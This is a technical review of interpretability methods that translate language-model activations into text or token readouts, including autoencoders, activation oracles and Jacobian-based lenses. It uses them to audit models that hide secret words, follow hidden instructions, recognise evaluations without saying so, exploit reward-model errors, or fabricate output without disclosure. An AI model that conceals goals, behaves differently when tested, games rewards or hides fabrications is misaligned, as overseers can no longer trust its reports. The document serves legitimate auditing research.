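Šekrst and Geld object more broadly that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does in the model, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. R only requires that the description identify the activation. V's false claims about the text are at least easy to check, and The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* puts V's accuracy at about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Claims about the model's beliefs can't be checked this way.

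Šekrst and Geld's example is the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test transcripts with ordinary use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Mentions of evaluation in V's texts rose and fell roughly as expected. According to Šekrst and Geld, these mentions would have changed in the same way if the activation represented only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark.

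The basic result holds despite this objection, since something in the activations does distinguish tests from real use. But the objection matters when explanations are chained across layers. A reader might predict from "the model believes this is a test" that later layers will represent a decision to behave well, but would have no reason to predict this from "the prompt is formatted like a benchmark".

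### Asking questions about an activation

Researchers had language models describe activations inserted into them before NLAs existed. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (*Patchscopes*) and Chen and colleagues (*SelfIE*) did this with models that had no special training, inserting the vector among the token embeddings or at an intermediate layer. The same year, Pan and colleagues (*LatentQA*) trained a model for the task. To get activations whose correct descriptions they already knew, they used conversations that opened with an instruction for the assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. They then trained the model to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations.

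Several groups built similar models for narrow purposes, including one that describes what a model believes about its user. The idea of also rebuilding the activation from the text dates to at least 2023, when Roger and Greenblatt proposed the Consistency Lens, a design close to the NLA. Chalnev developed a very similar pair of models independently of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training so that one model could answer many kinds of question. The prompt for their oracle states a layer number, has a placeholder for each activation, and ends with a question in plain English. At each placeholder they add the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at layer 1, after scaling v to the same length as h:

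h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions to an assistant. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. The rest need no human labels. In these, the oracle receives up to twenty neighbouring activations and predicts up to twenty tokens that came just before or just after them.

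Each oracle is trained on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model, so a single oracle can handle several depths, whereas NLAs would need separate training for each. However, the main tests by Karvonen and colleagues used only activations from the halfway point. Their oracles needed little compute, about 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

These tests measured how well the oracle could uncover information hidden in a model. Twenty models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On models that follow a secret instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. It only matched the existing method at identifying the harmful subject matter a model had been fine-tuned on. It was the best method on three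 of the four tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle merely recovers the input text from the activations and answers from that, an objection known as text inversion. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of a hundred people, then gave each model only the words "My name is" and a name. From the resulting activations, the oracle had to state facts about that person, such as their favourite food. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. Text inversion can't account for the correct answers, because they weren't in the input, but the oracle was still wrong most of the time.

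NLAs can also reveal information that is missing from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to twelve altered models with secret words, without retraining V for those models. V's text named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

An oracle's performance depends heavily on its training questions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. One oracle averaged 0.849 over five evaluations, including reward hacking, sycophancy and value leakage. The other, trained on different data, scored higher on reward hacking (0.950, compared with 0.808) but lower on the other four evaluations, and averaged 0.817.

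### How a question can cue its own answer

An oracle answers a question, and the question itself contains information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. V's texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, although nothing in V's prompt suggested a language. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might also have identified Russian, but the question would have supplied the word, and "yes" could have been a guess.

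When V was trained as an oracle on Pan and colleagues' data, simple rewordings of a question changed its scores by up to ten percentage points. It also confidently gave made-up reasons. For example, when it was asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

Some of these errors can be corrected. Oracles tend to favour the last option in a question, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two options and averages the results. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers and keeps only those that agree often enough. This removes random errors, but not the bias from a leading question, which affects every sample in the same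 way.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends testing oracles on questions that one can answer from the activations but not easily from the text alone. A good score on such questions is stronger evidence that the oracle is using the activations.

In a chain, cueing is worse than an ordinary error because it repeats across layers. If someone asks an oracle at 25%, 50% and 75% of the spider model's depth whether the model represents a spider, three answers of "yes" look like a stable intermediate step, but the word "spider" came from the question each time. An open question, such as which animal the model represents, would be safer, though it still presupposes that there is an animal. V's prompt is the same for every activation and mentions no animal.

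Neither kind of translator learns how activations change from one layer to the next. An oracle can take activations from several positions at once, but only from the same layer. V receives one vector, and R's score depends only on how well it rebuilds that vector, so training doesn't reward a text for fitting a neighbouring layer's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that later models will be able to identify which earlier tokens shaped a representation, or predict the result of a patching experiment. They caution that NLAs currently can't show how representations combine across layers, the geometry of those representations, or the model's algorithms.

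## Word readouts at every layer

Lenses are a family of translators that take far less compute than NLAs, so researchers can use one at every layer. A lens puts an activation through a simple mathematical map and returns a readout, a list of the tokens in the model's vocabulary ranked by score, instead of a written description. Reading the top tokens layer by layer gives a chain.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

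The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes an activation from an earlier layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, as the model does with its final activation. This gives a score, or logit, for each token. The method works to some extent because late activations have much in common with the final one. But the direction that represents "Mars" at a middle layer may differ from the one that raises the score of "Mars" at the end.

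Gurnee and colleagues compared several lenses on a prompt with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried to fix this by training an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer. They kept the model fixed and trained each map to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and reliable than the logit lens, which they call brittle.

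The tuned lens is less useful for finding intermediate steps because it predicts the output so well. On the Mars prompt, it gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. It is trained to use any early hint about the answer. If an activation shows only that the next word will be a colour, the lens gives the most likely colour, whether or not the model has computed it yet. "Mars" appears at some layers, but ranks below guesses about the output. In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage comes from the constant vector, which is the same for every input. A chain of tuned-lens readouts would therefore show the answer too early and leave out the steps before it.

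### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know what an activation makes the model more likely to say, which is a causal question. Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector δ to the activation h at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at position t and at every later position t′. For a small enough δ, the change at t′ is approximately

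(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ.

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry is the change in one number of the final activation per unit change in one number of h. Multiplying the result by W_U converts it into changes in token scores.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up two things: the model's general tendency to put a concept into words, and the use it is making of that concept in this context. On the spider prompt, a push towards "spider" might mainly raise the score of "8", because the later layers are about to look up a number of legs. In a story about an attic, the same push might raise "web". Averaging over many contexts dilutes these particular uses, and what remains is mostly the tendency to say "spider". So the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses one averaged matrix per layer:

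J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t],

where E is the average over positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text. The readout is

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l)).

The J-lens replaces all the layers above l with a single matrix, J_l. If J_l were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the logit lens. The J-lens extrapolates, because it takes a relationship that holds for small changes and applies it to the whole activation.

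Each row of W_U J_l is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Experimenters can use these J-lens vectors to measure how strongly a concept is present, and can also add, remove or swap them.

It is less obvious why averaging Jacobians should give a better result than fitting a map. Let g(h) be the final score of one token. The slope of the best linear fit to g is Σ⁻¹E[g(h)(h − μ)], where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations. If h is normally distributed, this slope equals the average gradient E[∇g(h)], by Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of argument to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and describes how non-normal activations and nonlinear layers make the two differ.

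The two methods also differ because the final score depends on the rest of the context as well as on h. A fitted map includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany h, while a derivative includes only the effect of changing h. Nanda (2026) gives a similar explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested. If a model is representing "basketball" at a middle layer, a regression predicts what the model will represent at the end, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. An infinitesimal push towards "basketball" is too small to trigger that processing, so the Jacobian reflects what is already in the activation at the middle layer.

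Nanda also points out that much of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions. For example, "basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Michael Jordan", but the model may well output it a few words later.

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts whose intermediate step is a known single token, and counted how often that token came near the top of the readout at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts (facts that take two steps to reach) and large on multi-step arithmetic and rhyme planning. The tuned lens came last. In a separate test of how well each lens predicts the model's next token, the tuned lens did best and the J-lens did worst.

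The J-lens also takes little compute to fit. Ten prompts are enough for it to beat the other two lenses. Nanda and two students used four prompts to fit one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about eight processor-hours (an hour on eight H200s). One layer's NLA for the much smaller Gemma-3-27B took hundreds of processor-hours.

### Three numbers in order

The clearest chain in the work of Gurnee and colleagues comes from an arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly continues "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. A person would compute 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, do not appear in the prompt or the answer.

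In the first third of the model, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 don't appear in the readouts at the last token. In the next layers, all three climb in rank together, and around layer 71 they separate. 21 reaches the top rank first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers.

The last of these steps is weak evidence, because near the output any lens shows the token the model is about to produce. The order of the earlier steps is more informative: 21 leads before 42 does, and 49 leads at neither point. The size of the gap between 21 and 42 is only approximate, because the experiment used 25 evenly spaced layers, about one for every four percentage points of depth, so eight layers amount to about two readings. All three numbers also climb together at first, which doesn't fit an account in which the model has no representation of 42 until it has finished with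 21. The model may compute rough values early and refine them, or the J-lens vectors for different numbers may overlap.

An order could also come from the lens, for example if it were more sensitive to some numbers than to others. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with patching and found that each value affects the computation at the same depths where the J-lens shows it. Nanda considers this important corroboration because the patching vectors came from average differences between activations rather than from the J-lens.

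Similar sequences appear when the arithmetic is unrelated to the text. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readouts went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers they switched to "edly", the next piece of the word.

The arithmetic result may not hold for every model. When Nanda and his students repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, those on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain this.

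### Replacing the intermediate step

For facts that take two steps, Gurnee and colleagues tested the causal claim by swapping concepts. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The strengths of the two concepts in an activation h are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for the fact that the two vectors aren't at right angles. The new activation is

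h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two strengths.

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, this swap changes Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* introduces the method with the same question on an open Qwen model, which answers correctly without written reasoning. Swaps also work on plans. Sonnet 4.5 completes a couplet with "the coming fight", and its activations contain "fight" before it starts the line. Swapping "fight" for "light" makes the line end in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

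They then ran the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time swapping the true intermediate for a random replacement from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the replacement. This happened on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

If the J-lens vector for "spider" contained a little of the vector for "8", swapping animals would also swap numbers, and the swap could succeed even if the model never used the animal. But then swapping the animals and swapping the numbers directly should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer.

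Nanda describes a related possibility, in which a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could combine a general "Frenchness" direction with an "is a capital" direction and get "Paris" without first identifying France. He considers this unlikely for the Claude models, because swapping the intermediate works much better than swapping the answer in the layers between the two steps. But on his Qwen model, swapping the answer worked better throughout. He suspects that the two-hop questions this model could answer were too easy and involved pairs, such as France and Paris, whose vectors are related in this way. Readouts might show "France" before "Paris" on both models, so the swaps are needed to see that the two-step account has much weaker support on Qwen.

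In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged activations from many prompts that imply China in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each vector into a part that a combination of 25 J-lens vectors can express and a remainder. The first part, which the J-lens can read, had only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on 6% when they stopped the model from rebuilding the concept's J-lens part in later layers.

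These experiments support two of the three claims a chain can contain. The arithmetic readouts support a claim about order, and the swaps support a causal claim, but only for the prompts on which they succeed. A failed swap doesn't refute the causal claim, because the J-lens vector may be a poor match for the model's own representation. The swaps also apply at every token position, so a successful swap doesn't show where in the text the model derived or used the concept.

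The evidence for a general rule is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues applied one swap, such as France for China, to several questions about the same subject, such as its capital, language and continent. The right answer for the replacement ranked first in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the directions the J-lens can find, or the J-lens vectors for number words don't match the representation the model uses. A rule such as "the model identifies the subject and then looks up the fact" is therefore plausible for countries but unproven for numbers.

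Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, such as circuit analysis, and puts the J-lens in the first group. The lens can show the variables "spider" and "8", but not how the layers get from one to the other. But he and his students found a possible exception. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases like "what does it mean", and these tokens appear in readouts on ambiguous sentences, sometimes just before "poem" or "song". Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise wordplay. For example, it answered a pun about a boiled egg being "hard to beat" with nutritional advice. If this preliminary result holds up, the lens can show some operations the model is about to carry out, as well as the results of earlier ones.

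### Early layers

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. They become meaningful around layer 38, and from about layer 92 they mainly show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers between these two points the "workspace". A J-lens chain therefore covers a little over half of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the earlier layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the J-lens fails to read them.

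One experiment suggests that something does change at that depth. The experiment used inputs that mixed two country names and measured, without the J-lens, how close each activation was to the activation for each country alone. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, they stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between the two.

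However, Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, showed that early layers do contain readable concepts. They suspected that errors build up as the gradient travels back through the layers, so the lowest layers get the worst estimates. To limit this, they changed how the gradient passes through three kinds of operation:

- Where the model divides an activation by its size to normalise it, they treat the size as a constant.
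- Where a neuron applies a nonlinear function, they treat the function as multiplication by a fixed number.
- Where two quantities a and b are multiplied together, they give each half the credit. Ordinary gradients would credit each with the full product ab, making 2ab in total.

None of this changes the model's output, and the extra computation is negligible. The resulting R-lens often identifies concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it gives "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2 (a layer number, not a percentage), while the J-lens doesn't until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks "Italy" below 1,000th. On nearly all of the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept lowered accuracy on 30 two-hop questions more than removing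 the J-lens direction did.

Concepts that appear early may be stored facts rather than steps towards an answer. On "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens gives "basketball" at the word "Jordan" by layer 4, before the model has reached the part about a sport. Nanda explains that models look up many facts about a person as soon as they read the name, and that later positions retrieve the ones they need. Someone who finds "basketball" at "Jordan" would therefore have to trace it to the last position to see whether the model uses it in its answer.

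The R-lens gave no advantage on the smallest models that Blank and colleagues tried, but its advantage grew with model size. The J-lens may also work only on models above a certain size. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to replicate it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have as rich a workspace as larger ones, or any at all.

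Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found another source of noise in the J-lens, which gives every position in its sample the same weight even though some have very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines these with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. It still uses one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they use the J-lens.

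### Concepts without a token of their own

All of these lenses can show only single tokens from the vocabulary, so a longer term appears in pieces, if at all. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Many models also split numbers into separate digits, so no single token stands for an intermediate result like 42.

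Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the *template lens*, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. After some rescaling, this average serves as a vector for the word, even if the word has several tokens. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Because these vectors come from points where the model is about to output the word, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, which makes it less suitable for chains.

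Their *oracle lens* can produce phrases that nobody has listed beforehand. It resembles an NLA, except that only the model that turns vectors into text is trained, while the model that turns text back into vectors stays fixed. They suspect this makes invented content less likely. On faulty code, the lens produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. For Haiku 4.5, it explained about 31% of the variance in activations, after a rescaling that makes this figure hard to compare with an NLA's.

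The Concept Lens, introduced in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), avoids most of this preparation. It takes high-ranking tokens such as "black" and has the model complete them into phrases, with the original prompt as context. It then places each phrase in a fixed, unrelated text, derives a vector from the model's activations there, and checks how well that vector matches the activation under study. On 2,400 prompts and five open models, the right concept reached the top ten at some middle layer in 36.6% of cases when the method started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for a template lens.

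The bottleneck is proposing the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases on every model. The proposals also depend on the prompt as well as the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time. The evidence for a phrase is therefore its agreement with the activation, not its presence on the list of candidates.

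In one example, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. The Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. The first phrase would be hard to express as a list of single tokens.

Even when a readout can include longer phrases, a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues consider it plausible that the model represents such relations in a form their lens can't show. In the middle layers, around 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The experiment with China showed that a small share of the variance can strongly affect the answer, but most of what an activation contains does not appear in the readout.

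### Visible but unused, used but invisible

A word in a readout can be correct and still not affect what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short passages in Spanish that never name the language. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the task was. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. This changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from Spanish to French when it was asked for the passage's language, and from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when that was the task, and still detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

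The swap shows that the Spanish continuation doesn't depend on the word "Spanish" at those positions, although someone who read that word at the middle layers would naturally connect the two. The model could still have taken the language from the passage, which the swap left unchanged.

Conversely, a model can perform a computation that doesn't appear in the readouts. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 breaks its lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appear in the readouts as it writes. Gurnee and colleagues intervened at every position to replace any count in the forties with one in the sixties, and the line breaks stayed where they were. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". The same swap changed this answer to "65". When they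 asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". They found the same pattern across eleven passages.

The model therefore has the count in all three tasks but puts it into a readable form only when the task requires reporting the count or calculating with it. An auditor can't conclude from an empty readout that the model isn't computing something. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and to raise false alarms. He recommends using it to suggest hypotheses about puzzling behaviour and using other methods to confirm them.

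Gurnee and colleagues also tested which kinds of task depend on readable concepts. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text is positive or negative hardly changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Readouts thus seem most informative when a model combines several steps without writing them down.

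For many practical tasks, however, the researchers can't predict whether the model will use readable concepts. Well-practised operations tend to run without these concepts, and the researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might too if training has reinforced it often enough.

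## Translators that take in several layers

What an auditor finds can depend on the choice of layer. In the audit of the model that exploited errors in reward models, only the NLA from a layer before the midpoint revealed the underlying motive. The failure at later layers was probably not due to a flaw in those NLAs, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier work on this model by Lindsey and colleagues also found no features for reward-model bias there.

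No single depth is best for everything. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested its standard NLA, trained only on layer 24 of 36, on versions of Qwen3-8B with secret words. For six of the words ("snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag"), V named the word more reliably from an early layer's activation than from layer 24's. Depth also matters for activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues got better results on three secret-keeping tasks with activations from halfway through the model than from 75% of its depth. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested oracles at every layer of four models. They could identify the secret word at layers 9 to 32 of Qwen3-8B, but only at about layers 37 to 58 of Qwen3.6-27B.

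The edges of such a band are hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles did much worse on activations from the first tenth of the model. They suggest this may be because those layers contain less of the relevant information and because the oracles were never trained on activations from so low in the model. So if "spider" first appears in a chain at layer 12, the model may have derived it there, or the translator may be unable to read earlier layers.

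### One translator at every layer

Training an NLA for each layer takes a lot of compute, so the design that needs the least is to train one and use it on every layer. An NLA trained only on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, works across more than half of the model. In a test on 2,000 texts from sources such as Wikipedia, PubMed and GitHub, V described activations from every layer and R rebuilt them from the descriptions. From layer 10 to layer 25, the cosine between the original and rebuilt activations stayed above 0.5, and FVE stayed above zero.

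A cosine of 0.5 means little by itself, because activations at the same layer are similar whatever the text is about. As a control, the test also gave R the description of a different text. The correct descriptions scored higher than the mismatched ones at every layer except the first two and the last, so V's descriptions contained information specific to the text at nearly every depth. Rescaling all activations to the typical length at layer 20 changed almost nothing, so the failures at the first two layers and the last come from the directions of the vectors.

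However, R always builds a layer-20 activation, whichever layer V has read. A good score at layer 15 shows that the activation there resembles the one at layer 20 in the respects that V's text covers. For a chain, the differences between layers matter more than the resemblance. A researcher who writes the newsletter iter.ca tried to find these differences by having a layer-20 NLA describe layers 18 and 22, then asking a language model to compare the two descriptions. The comparisons were poor and mostly picked up details that V happened to mention in only one description.

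The researcher suggests two causes. The first is that V was probably sampling its words with a lot of randomness, and always choosing the most likely word would have reduced the noise. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the errors of two reconstructions were larger than the change between them. The second cause is harder to fix. A layer-20 NLA can read layer 22 because the two layers are similar, but it never learned to read whatever is new in layer 22.

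That second argument seems right about changes in how the model encodes things, but too strong about what the activations contain. The six secret words are a counterexample, because V found them more often at early layers it hadn't trained on than at the layer it had. Presumably those early layers encode the words in directions that layer 24 also uses. A reused NLA can therefore support some claims about order, such as that a concept is present early and fades later, but not the claim that a concept is absent, because the model may have encoded it in an unfamiliar way.

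### Twenty-eight layers in, one layer out

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* responds to this sensitivity with an NLA whose V receives many layers at once. For one position in the text, V gets the activations after layers 8 to 35 as 28 vectors, each in its own slot in the prompt. R still rebuilds only the activation at layer 24, and the rest of the training is unchanged.

This multilayer NLA named the six difficult secret words more often than the standard NLA. It was also better at detecting concepts that the experimenters injected at layer 12, which is unsurprising because its V can read that layer directly. It did about as well or better on the other evaluations.

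One extension is to make R rebuild several layers, so that V has to describe them all. The same work tried this with layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, using two methods. One added extra tokens to the end of R's input and read a different layer's reconstruction from each. The other read each layer's reconstruction from the same-numbered layer of R. Neither was clearly better than rebuilding layer 24 alone.

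V's score depends only on how well layer 24 can be rebuilt from its text. Suppose the model represents "spider" at layer 15, uses it, and has cancelled it by layer 24. V receives the layer-15 activation, but writing "spider" would not improve its score, even though a chain should contain this kind of intermediate step. Some early content does get into the texts, as the secret words show, perhaps because traces of it remain at layer 24.

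The higher layers create the opposite problem. V also reads layers 25 to 35, where the model may already have its answer. If "8" is prominent at layer 33, V could mention it in a text meant to describe layer 24, and training would discourage this only if it made the reconstruction worse. Someone who read the text as a description of layer 24 would then think the model had the answer earlier than it did. Predictions about later layers based on that text would also look more accurate than they should, because the text already contained the answer.

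The work also gives V information from earlier positions by adding a 29th slot, which contains a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all those positions. The weights depend on learned matrices and on the current activation. This slot helped V identify the era in which a book was written but made little difference elsewhere. However, a reader can't tell from the text which positions the information came from.

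Averaging can also make information harder for V to recover. In another experiment, V received averages over windows of neighbouring positions. It named secret words less often as the windows grew, because the evidence for the word is concentrated at the start of the assistant's reply. In a different test, a broken tool made a task impossible and Qwen3-8B made up the missing information without disclosing it. V's texts mentioned the fabrication more often as the window grew, until the window was longer than the fabricated passage. The multilayer NLA avoids this kind of dilution across layers by giving each layer its own slot.

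### Oracles that read several layers

Activation oracles need little change to accept several layers. The prompt contains a placeholder for each combination of layer and position, grouped by layer, and the question follows as usual. Six layers and ten positions would take sixty placeholders, so the main drawback is a longer prompt.

Extra layers help most on questions unlike those in the training data. An oracle for Qwen3-4B that reads six layers answers up to 76.4% of questions correctly on seven unfamiliar yes-or-no tasks. That is about eleven percentage points more than an oracle that reads one layer, while reading three layers adds roughly seven points over one. On tasks from the training data, the number of layers makes hardly any difference. The largest gains are on simple properties of the text, such as whether it is in English or refers to a single person, where accuracy rises from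 around 60% to between 80% and 90%. The model may compute such properties in early layers, which a single-layer oracle misses because it reads only the middle of the model.

These gains may come from finding the best of the six layers for each question rather than from combining information across layers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives evidence that choosing a good layer accounts for much of the benefit. In a sweep over single layers of Qwen3-8B, scores peaked at layer 22, about 62% of the way through the model. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the score on a set of eleven evaluations by 0.025, and an oracle that read layers 21 to 25 together gained 0.05. The paper concludes that one layer at about 65% of the depth gives most of the gain, though the best depth may vary with the model and the task.

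For comparison, the work's full set of changes to oracle training raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435, and a better set of training questions contributed the most. Reading several layers helped make the answers less vague. Extra positions seem to matter at least as much as extra layers. When asked why the model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. The number of invented claims also fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations.

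Like the multilayer NLA, these oracles produce one text from many layers, and that text need not preserve the order of events. "The model represents a spider, a question about legs and the number 8" would be equally accurate whether the model derived 8 from the spider or took the shortcut. The translator receives the layers in order, but its training never rewards it for reporting that order. One could ask an oracle at which layer the spider first appears, but the six-layer oracle's training questions are about the text and the instructions to the model, so they don't teach it to compare layers.

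Composition, as defined earlier, needs at least two texts and a way to predict the later one from the earlier one. A description of the step between them could make that prediction possible. If the earlier text is "an animal that spins webs" and the later one is "a spider", the description of the step might be "identifies the animal that fits the description". Combining all the layers into one description makes it more complete, but leaves no separate earlier and later texts for a step to connect.

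### Describing a change

One way to describe a step is to translate the change, hₘ − hₗ, which is the sum of what the blocks between layers l and m added.

Translators can read some differences between activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". It took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and gave the result to V. Across NLAs for four models, 80% to 87% of V's texts named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted word. To check whether the added word alone could explain this, the researchers looked at analogies where V never named the answer when given only that word's activation. With the combined vector, 77% to 82% of V's texts still named it.

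Differences between two models' activations are harder to translate. The researchers subtracted an ordinary model's activation from that of a version with a secret word, at the same layer and position. An unmodified NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the word in 9.2% of its texts. Difference vectors lack the large component that all of a model's activations share, so they are unlike anything V was trained on. Further reinforcement learning on differences raised the rate to 35.8% on models that V hadn't seen, though an NLA for Gemma-3-12B only went from 5.9% to 10.0%. This extra training gave V a bonus for naming the right word, but nobody has a similar set of correct answers for what a group of layers does.

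Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also found differences between activations harder to describe than whole activations. They trained language models on descriptions of single features and scored the models' descriptions by how well each one predicts where the vector is active. The scores were around 50 out of 100 for whole activations and around 33 for differences between the activations for two related prompts.

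All these experiments take differences between vectors from the same layer. A difference between vectors from two layers also includes any change in how the model encodes information, so what works within a layer may not work across layers.

Hao tried the direct approach in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, using a natural language transcoder. V receives the change between two layers and describes it, and R rebuilds the change from the description. The first experiment used a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and covered all 24 of its layers at once, from the starting vector to the final activation.

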